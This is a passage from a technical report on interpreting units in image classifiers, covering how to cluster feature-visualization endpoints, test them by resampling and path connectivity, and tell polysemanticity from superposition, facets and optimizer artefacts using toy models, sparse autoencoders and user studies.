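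Another outside measure, LPIPS, compares two images by their activations in a standard image classifier. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used it to predict people's judgments about units in a ResNet50. In the earlier layers it scored up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) also found that LPIPS approximated people's judgments well, in a two-way choice and a matching task. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports user studies that support similarity and polysemanticity scores computed from embeddings. These results concern how images look to people, which may differ from how the unit responds to them.

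| Measure | May wrongly join | May wrongly split |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | Different subjects with the same layout | Shifted, resized or recoloured copies |
| Own activations | Different features in similar scenes | One feature in different scenes |
| Own activations, weighted by effect | Different features that reach the unit through the same lower neurons | One feature that reaches it through different lower neurons |
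| Outside model | Images that differ in ways it never learned to notice | One abstract shape on different objects |

Outside models also have trouble with optimized images because they were trained on real ones. Dreyer and colleagues used crops of real photographs partly for this reason. A simple check is to make several visualizations for each of a few class outputs, such as "golf ball" and "volcano", and see whether the outside model groups them by class. If it can't, it probably can't group the endpoints of a less familiar unit either.

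A reasonable plan is to cluster the images by their weighted activations, then repeat the clustering with an outside model. If the groups differ, the report should include both results. In the triangle example, the disagreement would be the most informative result because it would suggest that the neuron does not distinguish between two things that people see as different.

### Choosing the number of groups

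Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters by hand, and they flatten thousands of dimensions to a two-dimensional map, which can create gaps that don't exist in the full data. *NeuronScope* (2026), which studies neurons in language models, avoids both problems. It clusters in the full embedding space with HDBSCAN, a method that groups points by density and doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance, and uses the flat map only for display.

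Another common approach is to try several numbers of groups and keep the one with the best silhouette score. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) does this for the image patches that most activate a neuron. For each image, let d₁ be the average distance to the other images in its group and d₂ the average distance to the images in the nearest other group. The image's silhouette is

(d₂ − d₁) / max(d₁, d₂),

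and the overall score is the average. It approaches 1 for tight, distant groups and falls to about 0 when the groups overlap completely.

The silhouette is undefined for a single group, so this approach can never conclude that all the images belong together. The score can also be high when there is no gap between the groups. Points spread evenly along a line and split in the middle have an average silhouette of 0.63 (by calculation). The endpoints of a complex cell, spread over all positions of the stripes, could easily be split in this way. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) found that most of the neurons it rated as polysemantic had two or three clusters, but it searched only from two to five. To test whether there is only one group, a researcher can generate artificial points with the same overall spread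 but no gaps, cluster them in the same way, and check whether the real images score clearly higher.

Grouping and testing are unreliable with small samples. The same work ranked neurons by polysemanticity using the 50 patches that activated each one most. With only 10 patches, the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.21, and even with 40 it was only 0.42. Ten restarts are therefore too few to state the number of groups confidently, unless the images are very obviously different.

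### Testing the groups by resampling

A clustering is stable if small changes to the data leave the same images together and the same images apart, as *Estimating the Number of Clusters via Normalized Cluster Instability* (2016) defines it. *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity* gives an early version of the test, which clusters random subsets of the data and looks for groupings that persist. *Comparing clusterings and numbers of clusters* (2020) describes a later version by Fang and Wang:

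1. Draw two bootstrap samples, each made by picking n endpoints at random from the n available, with repeats allowed.
2. Cluster each sample into k groups.
3. Assign every original endpoint to a group under each of the two clusterings.
4. Count the pairs of endpoints that are together under one clustering and apart under the other.
5. Repeat many times, average the share of such pairs, and choose the k with the lowest average.

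Suppose one clustering divides ten images into groups of seven and three, and another moves one image from the larger group to the smaller. That image is separated from six others and grouped with three new ones, so the two clusterings disagree on 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%. With only ten images, one uncertain assignment therefore makes a large difference. *latrend* (2024), a software package for clustering, recommends at least 100 bootstrap samples.

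Prediction strength, a related measure, is computed by clustering two halves of the data separately and then assigning the second half's images to the first half's groups. In each of the second half's own groups, some share of the image pairs stay together under this assignment, and the prediction strength is the lowest such share. Tibshirani and Walther, who introduced the measure, recommend choosing the largest number of groups for which it stays above 0.8 or 0.9.

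Rare groups need separate attention because a bootstrap sample can miss them entirely. With ten endpoints, a sample misses a one-member group 35% of the time and a two-member group 11% of the time. With 59 endpoints, it misses a three-member group only 5% of the time. It also helps to compute stability for each group, since overall stability can look high when two large groups are stable and a third is not. *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* (2026) lists software that does this, including the R packages fpc and ConsensusClusterPlus.

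Even a perfectly stable clustering doesn't show that there is a gap between the groups. If the endpoints lie evenly along a line, a method set to find two groups will cut near the middle each time the endpoints are resampled.

### Following the response along a path

To test for a gap, take an endpoint A from one group and an endpoint C from another, and mix them pixel by pixel:

x(α) = (1 − α)A + αC, for α from 0 to 1.

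If the unit's response stays above the chosen threshold along the straight line between two images, they belong to the same mode at that threshold, however different they look. If the response drops below the threshold, they may still belong to the same mode, because the straight line is only one of many paths between them. For example, when two images show the same stripes shifted by half a cycle, the halfway mixture is plain grey and the response disappears. Sliding the stripes instead of blending the images would keep the response of Cadena and colleagues' model complex cell above 80% of its maximum.

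The next step is therefore to bend the path around its weakest point:

1. Find the mixture B with the lowest response.
2. Run gradient ascent from B, but remove the part of each step that points along the line from A to C. If g is the gradient and v = C − A, the step follows g − [(g·v)/(v·v)]v.
3. Call the result B′, and join A to B′ and B′ to C with straight lines.
4. Check the response along both lines, and repeat the procedure on any line where it still drops below the threshold.

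Without the restriction on the step, B could simply slide back towards A or C and leave the drop where it was.

The two-peak unit is an example of a failed search. On the straight line between its peaks, the objective falls to 2.88. Bending the path can't raise this minimum, because the line happens to cross the border between the basins at the border's highest point. The unit has two modes at any threshold between 2.88 and 4.5, and one mode below 2.88 (by calculation).

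A unit like this, with a known gap, is a useful control, since a test that always finds a path can't distinguish separate groups from connected ones. Another control is to run the test on pairs from the same group. If those paths dip as far as the paths between groups, the dips are little evidence that the groups are separate.

The path test can also wrongly connect two groups when the objective averages a channel's response over all positions. Suppose A is an image full of cat faces and C is full of car fronts. Gradually replacing A with C from left to right keeps the average high, except for some loss at the moving edge. This path would connect cats and cars even if no single neuron responds to anything in between. To avoid this, the test can use one neuron at one position.

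### Input-space mode connectivity

The bending procedure comes from *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2025). The paper's main experiments used the class outputs of a trained GoogLeNet and measured *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the chosen class, so lower is better. A loss of 0.001 corresponds to a probability of 99.9%, and a loss of 2.3 to about 10%.

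For their detailed examples, they chose pairs of photographs from the same class, such as "jackfruit", each with a loss of around 0.0001 or less. They computed 1,000 mixtures of the two photographs and picked the one with the highest loss as B. To get B′, they then ran 1,024 steps of Adam within the plane at right angles to the line, with penalties for moving far from B and for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. This removed the barrier, and the path through B′ stayed below a loss of 0.001. B′ looked almost the same as B. The largest pixel value in the difference between them was 1–5% of the largest in the original image.

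They also measured straight paths between 5,000 pairs of real images, five pairs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The peak loss had a mean of 2.27 and a median of 1.79, equivalent to probabilities of about 10% and 17%. These figures overstate the barriers because many of the photographs already had a substantial loss. The rise above the worse endpoint had a mean of 1.00 and a median of 0.47. A rise of 0.47 reduces the probability to 63% of its value at that endpoint.

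Vrabel and colleagues also made two images for "golf ball", starting from Gaussian noise and using a different regularizer for each. One looked somewhat like a golf ball, and the other was a high-frequency pattern with no recognizable content. Both had practically zero loss, and a single round of bending connected them. Any sensible clustering would put these images in different groups, even though they belong to the same connected region.

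The published version adds examples from a vision transformer and two smaller networks. Some newer transformers, trained with heavier regularization, never reached a loss below about 0.05 on the photographs, so the original threshold couldn't apply. In a smaller test, Vrabel and colleagues still connected such images, usually with three or more straight segments.

### Other evidence for connected regions

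Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already used a similar method on CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017). When a straight path left the class, they moved its midpoint back into the class and repeated the procedure on each half. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs of photographs with the same label, and for another 1,000 pairs in which one member was a random image altered until the network gave it that label. Their standard was looser than a loss of 0.001, since the class only had to remain the network's top prediction. About 80% of mixtures of two photographs from a class kept the label, but mixtures of five or more usually lost it.

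Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, joined sets of four images of the same class into loops and tried to fill each loop with a surface of images that all kept the label. If a loop can be filled, one route between two images on it can be gradually changed into the other without leaving the class. They filled all 6,000 loops they tried in six ImageNet classifiers.

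They also ran the kind of control that a path test needs, using an artificial region with a known hole. The method correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level per pixel, but it missed holes half that size or smaller. When they closely checked two finished surfaces, 8,444 of 8,450 points had the right label, so even a successful result holds only at the resolution of the checks.

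All three studies tested class outputs, and a hidden unit could behave differently. A neuron in an early layer responds to only a small patch of the image, so fewer pixels can be changed to get around a barrier. A class probability can't exceed 100%, so many different images can score close to the maximum, but the neuron's response has no natural ceiling.

Theory doesn't settle whether the groups are separate either. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that each class forms one connected region if no layer is wider than the input and some other conditions hold. The same argument seems to apply to the inputs that push a hidden unit above a threshold. But *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) explains that the theorem requires an activation function that rises everywhere and takes every real value. ReLU, the usual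 choice in image networks, does neither, because it outputs zero for all negative inputs. GoogLeNet also breaks the width condition, since its first layer has about 800,000 outputs for 150,000 inputs.

Gharesifard (2026), in *On the Topology of Neural Network Superlevel Sets*, studies the set of inputs for which an output exceeds a threshold. For many smooth activation functions, the number of separate pieces of this set has an upper limit that depends on the network's architecture and the domain of inputs, not on its weights. The limit is far too large to help in practice, since one factor in the formula is already about 10⁵⁷ for a network with ten logistic neurons.

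### Why small changes can connect distant images

Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 values. If each value moves by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the response, and the response is roughly linear over that distance, the total effect is about the same as moving 1,500 typical values over their full range. The optimizer can therefore fix a bad mixture with a nearly invisible change.

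Optimized inputs can be connected even in an untrained network. Vrabel and colleagues optimized two 32 × 32 images for a class output of an untrained ResNet18 and, after two rounds of bending, connected them with a path of four straight segments. Their attempt to make such inputs for an untrained GoogLeNet didn't converge. Swaminathan and Akgün filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights, though a loop that their method can't fill may still be fillable.

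Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that the connections come from *percolation*, the way that random open cells in a grid join up once there are enough of them. Divide the input space into tiny cubes, and call a cube open if the network's output there is close to the desired value. In d dimensions, each cube has so many neighbours that even a small chance p of being open is enough to link most open cubes into one giant cluster. In their approximation, the share P of open cubes in that cluster satisfies

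P = 1 − e^(−dpP).

With p = 0.001, this gives P ≈ 95% for 32 × 32 colour images and leaves out a negligible share for 224 × 224 images (by calculation).

The formula assumes that neighbouring cubes are open or closed independently, which is false for neural networks. Vrabel and colleagues expect the real correlations to make connections easier, but they have no proof. Their conjecture covers untrained networks and inputs chosen without reference to the weights. It doesn't cover feature visualizations, because the optimizer uses the weights to make them, so the evidence for these comes from the examples.

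### The number of modes depends on the allowed inputs

If a hidden unit behaves like these class outputs, its cat and car images may lie in a single connected region of pixel space. Restarts would still end in different places, since the region can have many local peaks, and the groups would still be real. But it would be false to call the unit multimodal over the set of all possible pixel arrays.

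One objection is that a connection through arbitrary pixel arrays exploits a weakness of the network and is weak evidence of what the unit detects in ordinary use. The straight path between two photographs passes through double exposures, and the change that repairs the worst one looks like an adversarial perturbation. Vrabel and colleagues point out that their search resembles the way gradient descent finds adversarial examples, and Swaminathan and Akgün note that their repaired images need not be natural ones.

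The reply is good if the question is about ordinary use, but a researcher who rejects a path for leaving the set of natural images must also reject endpoints that were never in that set. The high-frequency "golf ball" was no more natural than the images that connected it to the other endpoint.

There are several ways to limit which images the path can pass through. One is to run the path test on the codes of an image generator, so that every point on the path is an image the generator can make. Another is to require a minimum probability under a model of natural images. A third is to apply random jitter at every point on the path and average the responses. Each method allows different images and may give a different answer.

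The limit on allowed images can also be too strict. If only the photographs in a particular collection count, every photograph is an isolated point, and the unit has as many modes as there are photographs above the threshold. The number of modes can take almost any value between that extreme and the set of all pixel arrays, so anyone making a claim about modes has to specify the allowed images, the response threshold and the search that failed to find a path. For example, one could write, "Among images this generator can make, five rounds of bending found no path from the cat group to the car group that kept the response above 80% of the weaker endpoint's."

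## Deciding whether separate groups mean unrelated features

Suppose a unit's endpoints fall into two groups, cats and cars. The groups survive resampling, and no search finds a path between them. It is tempting to conclude that the unit detects two unrelated things, but groups like these can arise in at least four ways:

- *Facets of one concept.* The "movie theater" output responds to rows of seats and to a facade because both belong to a cinema.
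- *One invariance cut into pieces.* A complex cell responds to stripes in every position, but if the restarts stop at only three positions, they look like three groups.
- *Unrelated features sharing a unit.* Channel 55 of GoogLeNet, with its cats and cars, is the standard example.
- *Optimizer artefacts.* A group may consist of patterns that only an optimizer would produce, like the high-frequency "golf ball" of Vrabel and colleagues.

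A unit is polysemantic only if it responds to unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) likewise distinguishes polysemantic neurons from the multifaceted neurons that Nguyen and colleagues described in 2016.

The table shows what I would expect to find under each explanation.

| Explanation | Natural examples | Earlier units that feed the response | Decomposition of the layer |
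|---|---|---|---|
| Facets | Photographs of each kind, which people would give one name | Often a different set for each group | One direction for the concept, or one per facet |
| Cut-up invariance | Photographs that fill the gaps between groups | Sets that change gradually from group to group | One direction, or several similar ones along the range |
| Unrelated features | Photographs of each kind, with little in between | A different set for each group | Separate directions that also involve other neurons |
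| Artefacts | Few or no photographs like the endpoints | Sets that no strongly activating photograph uses | A poor fit to any combination of directions |

Artefacts and cut-up invariances are easier to identify. An artefact should often disappear when the regularizer changes, and the gaps between the groups of a cut-up invariance should fill in with more restarts or a diversity term. Facets are much harder to tell from unrelated features because their rows are almost the same. A cinema's seats and its facade share few edges or textures, so different earlier units probably detect them, just as different units detect cats and cars.

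### How superposition gives one neuron several peaks

Superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, is the most common explanation for polysemantic units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to find out when it happens. Each network receives a list x of feature values, compresses it to a shorter list h, and tries to recover the original:

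h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and b is a list of learned offsets. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features. The researchers choose the features, which nobody knows in a real network, so they can read from W exactly what each neuron responds to.

In their introductory example, the network has to fit five features into two dimensions. The result depends on *sparsity*, the share of inputs from which a feature is absent:

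- With dense features, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, it stores the four most important features as two pairs, and the members of each pair point in opposite directions.
- At 90% sparsity, it stores all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

Sharing dimensions causes errors mainly when several features are present at once. If the five features are independent, two or more are present in 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, but in only 8% at 90% (by calculation). When features rarely occur together, the network gains more from storing the extra features than it loses from the occasional errors.

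The pentagon shows how one neuron can respond to several things. The two neurons are the two coordinates of h. There is no activation function on h, so the pentagon can have any orientation. The following calculation places neuron 1 halfway between features A and B and gives every direction a length of 1.

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.81 | −0.59 |
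| C | −0.31 | 0.95 |
| D | −0.31 | −0.95 |
| E | −1.00 | 0 |

If only one feature can be present at a time, neuron 1 has equally high peaks at A and B. Neuron 2 has a peak of 0.95 at C and one of 0.59 at A. Someone who visualized neuron 1 would find two groups of endpoints with nothing in common.

The peaks also depend on the restriction to one feature at a time. If A and B can both be present, neuron 1 has a single peak of 1.62 where both are at full strength. A mixture of half A and half B still gives 0.81, so the straight path from A alone to B alone shows no dip. In images, two features often can't be present together because a small patch has no room for both a cat's face and the front of a car. Shared weights therefore give a neuron several peaks only if the features also exclude each other in the inputs we allow.

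The network can still distinguish A from B because neuron 2 is positive for one and negative for the other. When A is present alone, the sum Wᵀh is 1 for A, 0.31 for B and C, and −0.81 for D and E. ReLU removes the negative values, and an offset of −0.31 removes the small positive ones. The offset also reduces A to 0.69, but longer directions can make up for this. When A and D are present together, their directions add up to an arrow that points exactly along B, so the network wrongly outputs B.

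Elhage and colleagues are careful about the scope of these results, and write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Features that only minimization shows

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an even smaller case, with two features in one dimension. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the layer stores the single number

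h = f₁ − f₂.

A positive h indicates feature 1 and a negative h indicates feature 2. The network is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p², compared with p if the network stores one feature and always outputs zero for the other. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half. At p = 10%, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.10 without.

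Maximizing h shows feature 1 every time, however many restarts we run. Feature 2 appears only when we minimize h. If the unit is a direction or a neuron's value before its activation function, it makes sense to also run restarts that minimize the response. A neuron's output after ReLU is never negative, so minimizing it reveals nothing more.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must respond to more than one feature. This doesn't imply that a polysemantic neuron is evidence of superposition.

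The simplest counterexample, also from Shi and colleagues, is a rotation. Suppose two neurons store two features at right angles, one feature per neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, with weights of magnitude 0.71. But there are still only two features in two dimensions, and rotating them back separates them perfectly. In the pentagon, neuron 1 also responded equally to two features, so from that neuron alone we couldn't tell whether the layer held two features or five.

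For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the geometry of a set of features. The features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder (a rule for reading the features back) must recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Showing that a layer holds more features than dimensions also requires counting the features that the decoder can recover. Visualizations of one unit provide neither the directions nor the count.

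Rotations are less likely in layers with an activation function. Elhage and colleagues explain that applying a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately makes the neurons' directions special and encourages features to line up with them. But mixed responses can also arise by accident in training, even when features are encouraged to line up with neurons and there are enough neurons for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues described this in the forum post *Incidental polysemanticity* and in a 2024 workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*.

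They used a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues, with two main changes. It had at least as many neurons as features, and training included a penalty on the total activation, which pushed each feature onto a single neuron. The explanation goes as follows:

1. Before training, the weights are random, so each feature happens to affect one neuron slightly more than the others.
2. Training strengthens the largest weight and shrinks the rest, and that neuron usually ends up representing the feature.
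3. With m neurons, two given features start out with the same leading neuron with probability 1/m.
4. Half of these collisions have the same sign. The two features then interfere, and at least one of them loses its place on the neuron.
5. In the other half, the signs are opposite. The features don't interfere, so they can share the neuron permanently.

With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so in a network with m neurons we should expect about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the number of polysemantic neurons fitted this formula well. The formula gives 64 for the narrowest network and 4 for the widest, which has 16 neurons for every feature. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons.

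The training data never contained two features at once. A reader of the post predicted that this kind of polysemanticity would largely vanish if features appeared together often enough. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that this assumption matters, but thought it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together. They left open how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from accidents of this kind.

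In this toy network, the two features on a shared neuron always have opposite signs, so maximization would show only one of them. Cats and cars both raise channel 55's response, so this exact mechanism can't explain why they share a channel. The post mentions that two features might also share a neuron with the same sign if they never occur in the same context and the network can use the context to tell them apart.

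### Tracing what feeds the unit

Since the cause is hard to establish from a single unit, it makes more sense to test first whether cats and cars activate the unit by different routes. *PURE*, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, is designed to do this. It divides the unit's top photographs into two clusters by their activations in the layer below, with each activation weighted by its effect on the unit, as described earlier. The centre of each cluster defines a "virtual neuron" that represents one route, and *PURE* assigns each new image to the virtual neuron with the nearest centre.

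In a ResNet-50, Dreyer and colleagues split one neuron into lipstick and boars, another into printed letters and orcas, and a third into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Other splits produced more similar groups, such as white spots on dark round objects and white spots on bird wings, which could be facets of a single feature.

They estimated the number of polysemantic neurons by clustering the same photographs with CLIP and measuring how much farther apart images were across clusters than within them. The difference was large for a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons. But when they picked five neurons at random, they described three as polysemantic. If "a few hundred" means 300, a random sample of five would contain three or more such neurons only about 3% of the time. They therefore probably used a looser standard when judging by eye than when measuring distance. Any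 reported percentage of polysemantic neurons should include the threshold used.

At least two of the neurons seemed to have three features, which a two-way split can't separate, so the earlier checks on the number of groups apply here too.

The same calculation works on endpoints. If the cat endpoints and cat photographs activate the unit through the same neurons in the layer below, the endpoints probably show something the unit responds to in photographs. An endpoint that relies on neurons not used by any strongly activating photograph is more likely to be an artefact.

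The weights come from gradients, so they describe only the effect of small changes. A stronger test is to replace the activations of the lower neurons that matter most for cats with their averages, then measure the unit's responses to cats and cars. For example, if this cuts the response to cats by 80% and the response to cars by 5%, and doing the same to the car neurons has the reverse effect, the unit responds to cats and cars through largely separate lower neurons. If both responses fall by similar amounts, the two groups depend on something in common.

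Separate routes rule out the simplest alternative to unrelated features, which is that one detector in the layer below drives both groups. The features could still be related. For example, the "movie theater" output could receive its seats and its facades by separate routes, even though both are parts of a movie theater.

### Decomposing the whole layer

If features are directions that involve many neurons, a more complete approach is to look for all the directions in the layer and see which ones contribute to the unit. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder*. It takes the layer's activations h, turns them into a much longer list z, and then rebuilds h from z:

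z = ReLU(Eh + b)
ĥ = Dz + c

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of z at zero. Each column of D is a direction in the layer, and the matching entry of z is its strength for the current image. The directions together form a *dictionary*. In the pentagon, an ideal dictionary would have five directions, one for each feature, although the layer has only two neurons.

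A dictionary divides the response of neuron k into separate contributions:

hₖ ≈ cₖ + Σ Dₖⱼ zⱼ.

We can therefore run each endpoint through the network and list the dictionary entries that contribute most to the response. Suppose the response is 10 for both a cat endpoint and a car endpoint. If entry 12 contributes 8 in both cases, the two groups probably show one feature. If entry 12 contributes 8 for the cat and entry 340 contributes 7 for the car, they probably show two. Photographs that activate each entry can help identify the features. If all the entries together explain only 3 of the 10, the dictionary doesn't describe the image well. That may happen with optimized images, because these autoencoders usually learn from the activations of natural images.

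A dictionary entry may not match exactly one feature of the network. Known errors include *splitting*, in which several entries share one feature, and *hedging*, in which one entry mixes several. Researchers had mostly blamed splitting on dictionaries that are too large and had explained both errors by correlations between features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that both errors can occur in small dictionaries too, and that they depend on how often features occur together rather than on their correlation. These two measures can differ widely. Two independent features that are each present in half of all inputs have no correlation but occur together in 25% of inputs, while two features that always occur together, but only in 1% of inputs, are perfectly correlated.

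Splitting is a particular problem here, because a dictionary could easily contain separate entries for cinema seats and facades. Finding one entry for each group is therefore as consistent with two facets of one feature as with two unrelated features.

Shi and colleagues collect other reasons for caution. Accurate reconstruction doesn't identify the true directions, because different dictionaries can explain the same activations. In one theoretical analysis they cite, the best possible sparse autoencoders recovered the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity. In another study, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. (A new training run may also produce different entries.)

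To keep such claims apart, Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels. A feature may be

1. represented in the layer at all,
2. readable by a stated type of decoder,
3. identified as a particular direction,
4. part of a reconstruction that can replace the layer's activations without changing the network's behaviour,
5. shown by intervention to affect behaviour through the claimed route, or
6. part of an explanation that correctly predicts new results.

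Matching an endpoint to a dictionary entry suggests level 3 but doesn't establish it. Level 5 requires removing the entry's contribution and checking that later layers change as the claim predicts.

### Distributed directions compared with neurons

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested whether people find directions easier to recognize than neurons. They chose 80 neurons from a ResNet50 and found one direction for each:

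1. Take the 300 photographs that activate the neuron most.
2. Collect the layer's activations for these photographs in a table A.
3. Factor A into ZDᵀ, where Z and D contain no negative numbers and D has ten columns. Each column is a *concept vector*, a direction in the layer that stands for a recurring visual pattern.
4. Keep the vector that is most often the strongest in these photographs.

Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a neuron or a direction, and nine that hardly activated it. They then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a second experiment, the contrasting photographs had subjects as similar as possible to those of the strongly activating ones, so that people couldn't solve the task just by recognizing the general subject. A third experiment combined natural photographs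 with feature visualizations.

| Experiment | Neurons | Directions | Participants analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.8% | 83.5% | 138 |
| Photographs with matched subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% | 133 |
| Photographs and visualizations | 74.1% | 80.0% | 122 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and they grew with depth in the network. Of the 560 people recruited, 393 passed the practice and attention checks. Colin and colleagues also set each neuron or direction to zero and measured the drop in the network's class score. The drop was larger for directions than for neurons in all but the earliest group of layers.

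These results support using directions as units, especially in deep layers. They are weaker evidence about how many unrelated features a neuron has. The selected direction is by design a common theme among the neuron's own top photographs, so its images should look more alike even if the neuron responds to several facets of one concept. The other nine directions were not tested. The neurons' scores were also well above 50%, so their top photographs usually had something visible in common.

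Colin and colleagues warn that the task measures how visually coherent a set of images is, which is only a loose proxy for understanding. They also use "superposition" to mean that a neuron responds to several unrelated patterns, which this report calls polysemanticity. Their experiments do not test whether the layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

### Clustering before visualizing

*VITAL*, which matches an image's internal activations to those of real reference images, can also separate the features of a channel. Görgün and colleagues divided 1,000 image patches into clusters with k-means and made a visualization for each cluster, using 50 patches as references.

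They showed the results for four channels of a ResNet50:

| Channel | What the separate visualizations show |
|---|---|
| 485 | burrito; dog's body |
| 909 | mattress; racing car |
| 1431 | abacus; bell pepper |
| 1524 | submarine; lotion; bulbul (a songbird) |

An ordinary visualization of each channel, made with Fel and colleagues' method, mixed these things in one image. The separate pictures are much easier to name.

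The pictures aren't independent evidence that the channels are polysemantic, though. The clustering comes first, and each image is made to resemble its cluster, so any sufficiently different clusters will give different images. In another experiment, Görgün and colleagues divided the training photographs of each of three classes into ten clusters and made one visualization per cluster. The images covered the varied appearances of each class, which are facets by definition. So the same procedure separates facets of one concept as readily as it separates mattresses from racing cars.

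Checking how strongly each picture activates the channel is also useful, because VITAL doesn't maximize the response. Across 90 neurons, without the split into clusters, its images activated the neuron more than a photograph from that neuron's top 50 about 56% of the time, compared with 26% for the method of Fel and colleagues. VITAL's images therefore seem to activate neurons strongly on average, but the image from a particular cluster might not. If the "burrito" image hardly activated channel 485, the burritos might be there only because k-means has to assign every patch to a cluster.

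### What measures of polysemanticity count

Several measures try to replace these judgments with a number, but each depends on what it counts as a separate concept.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active neurons for more than one class of text. The paper tested the language model GPT-2 on IMDB, a set of film reviews with two classes, positive and negative. More than 60% of the most active neurons for one class were also among the most active for the other, well above the 30% expected by chance. But positive and negative reviews share most of their vocabulary and subject matter. A neuron that responds to talk of actors would therefore count as polysemantic, although it may have only one feature.

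*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may respond to two concepts only because they share a word, such as "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers. It notes that earlier work on polysemanticity didn't check for shared word forms, and proposes a measure of this effect, R_lex. Similarly, an image unit may respond to two subjects because they share a colour, texture or outline.

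Shi and colleagues propose a measure for whole layers called the *packing degree*, which is the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means the layer holds more usable features than dimensions. In their example with two features in one dimension, the packing degree is 2 with an unrestricted decoder if the features are sparse enough. With a linear decoder, no set of features meets the stated accuracy unless we accept losing half the variation in each. The measure is well defined for toy models, but for a trained network it requires a list of features that we don't have.

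### Unrelated according to whom?

All these methods rely on a person or another network to decide whether two things are related. A critic could argue that "polysemantic" then describes the observer's concepts more than the unit. The neuron that probably detects triangles in both dog ears and toy windmills supports this objection. Dreyer and colleagues themselves ask whether the goal should be to separate images that look different or images that the model treats as different.

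Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature, and the objection affects each differently:

- *Any function of the input.* This removes the observer, but "cat or car" then counts as a single feature, and no unit could ever be polysemantic.
- *Any property that people can understand.* This makes the observer's concepts decisive, and excludes properties that a network has discovered but people haven't yet understood.
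- *Any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.* This depends on networks instead of people. Elhage and colleagues had this definition in mind, although they call it slightly circular.

We can at least partly test the definition based on larger networks. Cars already meet it in GoogLeNet, which has a fairly pure car detector. If larger image classifiers reliably have separate neurons for cats and for cars but never one for both, that would be good evidence that the mixture in channel 55 is not a feature in its own right. A failure to find separate neurons would be weaker evidence, because the networks we searched might have been too small.

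*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) suggests a statistical standard. If two features are independent random variables that don't interact in the process that generates the data, we can confidently call a neuron that combines them polysemantic. This works well in toy models, where the researcher generates the data, but is hard to apply to photographs. In a collection like ImageNet, where most photographs have one main subject, cats and cars rarely appear together, but neither do the inside and the outside of a cinema, so how often two features appear together may not show whether they are related.

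The objection is weaker once the claim is specific enough to test. Anyone who thinks that two groups share a hidden property can name it and make images that separate it from the subjects. For the windmill neuron, these could be plain triangles on a grey background, dogs with floppy ears, and windmills with round blades. If the triangle explanation is right, the plain triangles should activate the neuron much more than the other two do. If the dogs and windmills still activate it without their triangles, that explanation fails.

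Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that the cats and cars channel 55 responds to share a property, but a sceptic may still suspect one, such as two round, shiny spots side by side, which could be eyes or headlights. This is easy to test by painting out the eyes and headlights in photographs and measuring the response again.

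## Checking the reading against natural images, people and recorded neurons

Even a complete list of a unit's peaks doesn't determine how it responds to ordinary images. Suppose the peaks show cat faces and the fronts of cars. Two units with these same peaks might still differ, with one responding to anything with wheels and the other only to a radiator grille that fills the frame. We therefore can't predict from the peaks alone whether a unit will respond to a street photograph with a small, half-hidden car. Natural images also follow a different distribution from the one that restarts sample, so claims about a unit's ordinary behaviour need to be tested on natural images.

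### What a maximum and a minimum leave open

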